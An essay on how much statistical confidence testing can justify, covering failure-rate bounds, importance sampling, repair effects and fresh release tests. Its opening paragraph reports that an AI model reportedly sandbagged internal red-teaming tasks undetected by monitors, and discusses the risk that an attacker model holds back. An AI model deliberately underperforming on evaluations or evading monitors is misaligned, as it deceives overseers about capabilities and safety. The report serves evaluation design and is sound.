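Human attackers are slower than GPT-Red, but they do not share its training. This difference matters more now that Astra has quietly underperformed on red-teaming work and OpenAI's monitors have mostly missed it, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*. If a company builds its next attacker from such a model and the attacker finds few failures, the company will need outside tests to tell whether the agent is robust or the attacker held back.

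## How much confidence testing can justify after faults are fixed

Suppose engineers search a design for failures for a month, repair everything they find, and then search again and find nothing. They have good reason to trust the design more than before, because they have removed several ways it used to fail. Engineers usually mean this kind of trust when they talk about confidence. Statistical confidence is narrower. It applies to an upper limit on the system's failure rate, and it depends on how likely the tests were to expose a system that exceeds that limit. A month of searching and repairing can justify much more trust in the design while providing almost no statistical confidence.

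### What a run of passes establishes

Let *p* be the probability that the system fails in one use. Testers draw *n* uses independently from the operational profile, so that conditions turn up in the tests as often as they do in service. The chance that every test passes is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If they all do pass, the testers can reject any value of *p* that would have made this result very unlikely. Taking "very unlikely" to mean less than 5%, the limit is where

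(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

*n* log(1 − *p*) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. So the failure probability is below about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, and below about 4.6/*n* at 99%. Strictly, the 95% is a property of the method. A system whose failure probability is above 3/*n* would pass all the tests less than 5% of the time.

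Fremont and colleagues tested each version of TaxiNet on about 4,000 random runs. If a version had passed them all, they could have been 95% confident that its failure probability in those scenes was below 0.00075, or about one in 1,300. That would have been much better than the actual results, but a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each taxied eight times a day could still have averaged six failures a day.

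The bound holds only if the tests are independent and match the operational profile, the oracle catches every failure, and the system stays the same throughout. Selecting tests carefully does not make up for running too few. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) compares 4.6 million passes on typical inputs with one pass in each of 100 categories taken from a specification. The 4.6 million passes give 99% confidence that the failure probability is below one in a million, while the 100 passes support a limit of only about one in 25.

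### One failure in a billion hours

For a system that runs continuously, testers can count hours instead of uses. The most commonly quoted target for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. This is a reasonable target. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and that the computer in question may be one of many on board. But demonstrating this rate at 95% confidence takes about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years.

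Testing many copies at once still takes too long when the failure rate is very low. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The first failure would appear after about 114,000 years on average with ten copies running, and after 114 years with 10,000 copies. They thought more than ten copies would rarely be affordable. Running the tests faster than real time would help with a system that handles one input a day, but a flight control system handles ten or more a second and uses most of its computer's capacity, so its tests can't be sped up much.

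Simulation has changed part of this argument, because a simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time on 1,000 machines would get through three billion hours in about four months. However, the result would bound the failure rate only in the simulator. If the simulator leaves out a condition that causes a failure once in ten million hours, the real failure rate is at least 100 times the target, and more simulated flying will not reveal it.

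Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as results come in. For an observer with no initial opinion, they show that after *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is

*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

A thousand hours of testing without a failure gives an even chance that the system will survive the next thousand. An observer who starts with a favourable opinion can conclude more, but mostly because of that opinion. For example, someone who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, and is willing to test for a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing begins.

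Such a belief could come from a good record with earlier products. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer had no prior opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. In practice, nobody can usually tell whether the first ten products met a target of one failure in a billion hours.

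Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each version fails once in a million executions, runs once a second and fails independently of the others, the system has about a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour. Without independence, the chance could be as high as one in 100. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that three versions almost never fail together takes as much testing as showing directly that the whole system is reliable.

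According to Littlewood and Strigini, the committee that wrote DO-178B considered ways of estimating the probability of remaining software errors but found none trustworthy enough, so the standard sets no numerical requirement for them. They find it more satisfying to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be so reliable. The UK nuclear guidelines of the time did not allow designers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, which pushed them towards separate backup mechanisms. Testers can check a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands by running about 30,000 demands without a failure.

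### From a search to an estimate

AST made the trajectory predictor fail in 88% of runs, but that figure is not an estimate of the predictor's failure rate in use. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) state in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* that unless testers sample inputs from the operational profile, the share of inputs that fail has "no necessary relation" to the probability of failure in use.

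Importance weighting can recover an estimate if the testers know how much more common they made the dangerous conditions. As an invented example, suppose strong gusts occur in one landing in 10,000, and a tester puts them into half of 1,000 simulated landings. Of the 500 landings with gusts, 100 fail, while all 500 calm landings pass. Gusts were 5,000 times as common in the tests as in service, so each failure counts as 1/5,000 of a failure:

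(100 × 1/5,000) / 1,000 = 0.00002

The estimated failure probability is two in 100,000, although 10% of the runs failed. Random sampling would have needed about five million landings to produce 100 failures.

The weak point is the calm landings, which make up nearly all real landings. By the 3/*n* bound, 500 passes show only that fewer than 0.6% of them fail, a limit 300 times the estimate. A single failure among them would have raised the estimate about a hundredfold, because each calm landing counts as two. To lower the limit to two in 100,000, the tester would need 150,000 calm landings without a failure. Importance weighting greatly reduces the number of tests needed to measure a danger the testers already know about, but it does little to rule out an unknown one.

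If gusts are three times as common as the tester assumed, the failures they cause are also three times as common as estimated. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, warn that finding failures faster may give misleading probabilities. Correcting them is especially hard for the tree search in AST. It doesn't draw from a fixed distribution, so the tester can't weight its 4,394 failing routes by a simple ratio.

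The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, treats searching for failures and estimating their probability as separate techniques, but newer methods try to do both with the same runs. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues fit a statistical model, called a surrogate, to a small number of runs of the real system. They use the surrogate's predictions of which inputs will cause failures to choose the next runs. Once the surrogate is good enough, they estimate the failure probability by importance sampling on the surrogate, which takes almost no computation per run.

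Sampling from a surrogate model is attractive when one simulation takes minutes or hours. However, if none of the real runs came near a small region of failures, the surrogate may not contain that region, in which case a million samples from it won't find the failures. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a similar procedure, in which testers find the likely failure region, concentrate tests there and then certify the failure probability statistically. Keeping certification separate seems wise, since the model that guided the search may be wrong about where the failures are.

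### Two defects

Consider a program with two defects. Defect A causes a failure once in 1,000 uses and defect B once in a million. The chance that 5,000 random tests will hit A at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>5,000</sup> = 99.3%

and the same calculation for B gives 0.5%. Repairing A lowers the program's failure probability from 0.001001 to 0.000001, about a thousandfold. Repairing B alone lowers it from 0.001001 to 0.001, which no user would notice. Random testing is very likely to find the defect that matters more, and for the same reason that it matters more.

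A search can do much better than this or much worse. Let *q<sub>i</sub>* be the chance that defect *i* causes a failure in one real use, and *d<sub>i</sub>* the chance that one test exposes it. If the engineers repair perfectly whatever *T* tests expose, Frankl and colleagues show that the expected failure probability afterwards is the sum over all defects of

*q<sub>i</sub>* (1 − *d<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*T*</sup>

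For random tests from the operational profile, *d<sub>i</sub>* equals *q<sub>i</sub>*. The table applies the formula to 5,000 tests of the two-defect program, with invented detection rates for two searches:

| Method | Chance of finding A | Chance of finding B | Expected failures per million uses after repair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random tests | 99.3% | 0.5% | 7.7 |
| Search that exposes A and B once in 100 tests each | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 0 |
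| Search that exposes B once in 100 tests and A once in 10,000 | 39% | almost 100% | 607 |

The search in the last row produces about 50 failures if nobody repairs B along the way, ten times as many as random testing, but it leaves the program nearly 80 times less reliable than random testing does. Frankl and colleagues call the extreme version of this the "debugger's nightmare", in which testers keep finding and repairing defects that rarely affect anyone.

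Their calculation counts all failures as equally bad, as they acknowledge. If defect A makes a display flicker and defect B turns off an engine, engineers should repair B first. Engineers can do the calculation separately for each severity level, but they still need to know how often the catastrophic failures would occur.

### Finding faults or measuring reliability

Hamlet and Taylor observe that testers should use unusual inputs to find failures and ordinary inputs to learn how a program will behave from day to day. They also examined the common practice of dividing inputs into categories and testing a few from each. In one set of models, random tests were at least 80% as likely as these category tests to find a failure. Categories gave a real advantage only when they concentrated tests where failures were likely. Hamlet and Taylor therefore recommended "suspicion testing", which gives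 extra tests to code written by the least experienced programmer, code that has failed before and code changed late in the project.

The Cleanroom school of development went further and largely gave up looking for bugs. Its programmers tried to prevent errors with formal methods, and testers then ran random tests that matched expected use. Critics said this would lead to false confidence. Frankl and colleagues report that experienced developers of flight control software found the idea profoundly disturbing.

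Testing that is better at finding defects can be worse at reaching a reliability target. Frankl and colleagues constructed a program with one large defect, which causes a failure in 1% of uses, and five small ones at 0.1% each. The aim is to bring the total failure probability down from 1.5% to 1% with six tests, which requires repairing either the large defect or all five small ones. One tester has a 50% chance of exposing any given small defect with a single test. This tester finds at least one defect 97% of the time, compared with 9% for random testing, but reaches the target only 4% of the time, compared with 6%.

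Random testing, however, becomes impractical once only rare defects are left. After the engineers have repaired defect A, they would need three million random tests for a 95% chance of finding defect B. Frankl and colleagues conclude that for extremely reliable systems, deliberately looking for failures is the only option that offers some hope of improving them further. This approach can't show how reliable the system has become.

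The choice therefore depends on how often the system currently fails. TaxiNet failed almost half of its random runs, so its testers did not need a search. The trajectory predictor handled 5,000 published routes without a failure, which puts its failure probability on such routes below about 0.06%, so further random samples of those routes were unlikely to reveal much. A team can find out which case applies by testing a modest random sample before running a more elaborate search.

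### What a repair does to earlier evidence

The 3/*n* bound applies to one fixed version of a system. Strictly, any change, even a one-line correction, produces a new version and resets the count of passes to zero, because a bad repair can make a system much worse. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to gain high confidence that a repair has introduced no new fault is to run the repaired software for a long time without seeing one. They also cite evidence that some large systems eventually reach a point where the next repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

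Rerunning the old tests on the repaired version and counting the passes gives engineers unjustified confidence, even if every repair is perfect. Suppose a program has 1,000 defects, each of which causes a failure once in a million uses, for a total failure probability of 0.001. Engineers run 4,000 random tests, see four failures from four different defects, repair them, and rerun the same tests, which now all pass. The bound for 4,000 tests without a failure would put the failure probability below 0.00075, but 996 defects remain and the true value is 0.000996. With a program like this, the engineers would reach the same false conclusion almost every time, because they have repaired exactly the defects that these tests could detect.

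Some programs do contain many faults that each rarely cause an error. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

The original 4,000 tests still provide some evidence about the repaired version. Four failures in 4,000 independent tests put the old version's failure probability below about 0.0023 at 95% confidence. If the repairs added no new failures, the new version can't be worse than the old one, so this bound holds for it too. The engineers can't justify a tighter bound by recounting the four failures as passes.

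To do so, they must assume that the repairs did no harm. That assumption is easier to defend for a check on close waypoints than for a retrained neural network, such as the driving planners that Li and colleagues updated.

### Reliability-growth models

After many repairs, engineers can use a reliability-growth model to estimate the latest version's reliability from the trend in times between successive failures, each followed by a repair. If those times keep getting longer, the estimate reflects the improvement, and engineers don't have to start collecting evidence from scratch after each repair.

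Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the average time to the next failure, as estimated by a model, was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units of running time, it was 1,054 units. Nearly 12 times as much testing had raised the estimate less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini expect diminishing returns because the defects that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later defects take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

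These models require tests that resemble real use, so failures from a targeted search can't go into them unadjusted. Most also either assume that repairs succeed or average out the ones that don't. No model is accurate for every program, but engineers can compare each model's past predictions with what happened next and drop the models that predicted badly. Littlewood and Strigini consider the methods good enough for fairly modest reliability targets.

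Butler and Finelli fitted a simple model to data from an experiment in which each repair reduced a program's failure probability by about three quarters on average. Under this model, the program would need 23 repairs to reach a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight, with ten inputs a second. But the 23rd defect would cause so few failures that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it. The estimate assumes that a trend fitted to six repairs continues for another 17.

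### Carrying belief across a repair

A Bayesian argument can carry evidence over more directly, by treating the chance of a bad repair as something to estimate. Suppose earlier testing has convinced the engineers that the system fails about once in 10,000 uses. They then make a small repair to remove a rare hazard. They are 95% sure that it did no harm, and think that if it did, the system now fails once in 1,000 uses. They run 3,000 fresh random tests, which all pass. A harmed system would manage this about 5% of the time and an unharmed one about 74% of the time, so the probability that the repair did harm becomes

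(0.05 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.74) ≈ 0.4%

If the engineers had ignored the earlier evidence, they would have needed 30,000 failure-free tests to show, at 95% confidence, that the system fails less than once in 10,000 uses.

The saving depends on how often a bad repair is assumed to make the system fail. If it would fail once in 5,000 uses instead of once in 1,000, the same 3,000 passes reduce the probability of harm only from 5% to a little under 4%. An assessor should therefore ask where both the 95% and the one-in-1,000 figures came from. A good answer would be based on how earlier repairs to the same software turned out, not on the engineers' confidence in their own work.

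### Why the final tests have to be new

In the example with 1,000 tiny defects, 4,000 new random tests would very likely have exposed the problem, because the repaired program had only about a 2% chance of passing them all. The new tests are no harder than the old ones, but nobody has used them to decide what to repair, so the remaining defects are as likely to appear in them as in real use.

Hamlet and Taylor make the same point about tests that target a particular kind of fault. Once engineers have fixed the faults those tests exposed, there is no reason to think the tests have any further bearing on reliability. They consider a release test assembled from old debugging tests "particularly untrustworthy". Engineers can keep the old tests as regression tests, but passing them reveals little about failures nobody has seen yet.

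New tests are easy to produce when a simulator generates conditions at random. The team sets the version, the operational profile, the oracle and the number of tests in advance, then draws new random seeds. This is harder for language-model agents, because attackers respond to the defence and there is no stable operational profile to sample from. Even if the company keeps its evaluations out of training, the 3/*n* bound does not cover an attacker who changes tactics.

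If a system fails its final test, the engineers will want to repair the fault and try again. If they draw 4,000 new tests each time, the system will eventually pass by chance, even if the repairs don't improve it. A system with a failure probability of 0.00075 per test has a 5% chance of passing one round. If ten successive repairs fail to improve it, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one of the ten rounds that follow them.

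The team can correct for this by making each round stricter than the last, so that the chances of wrongly passing add up to no more than 5%. It could allow a 2.5% chance in the first round, 1.25% in the second, and keep halving it in each later round. To support the same limit of 0.00075, the first round would need about 4,900 passes and the second about 5,800, with roughly 900 more in each round after that. The extra tests take little time in a fast simulator. The team must also report every round, including those the system failed, because an assessor who sees only the last 5,800 passes can't tell how many attempts came before them.
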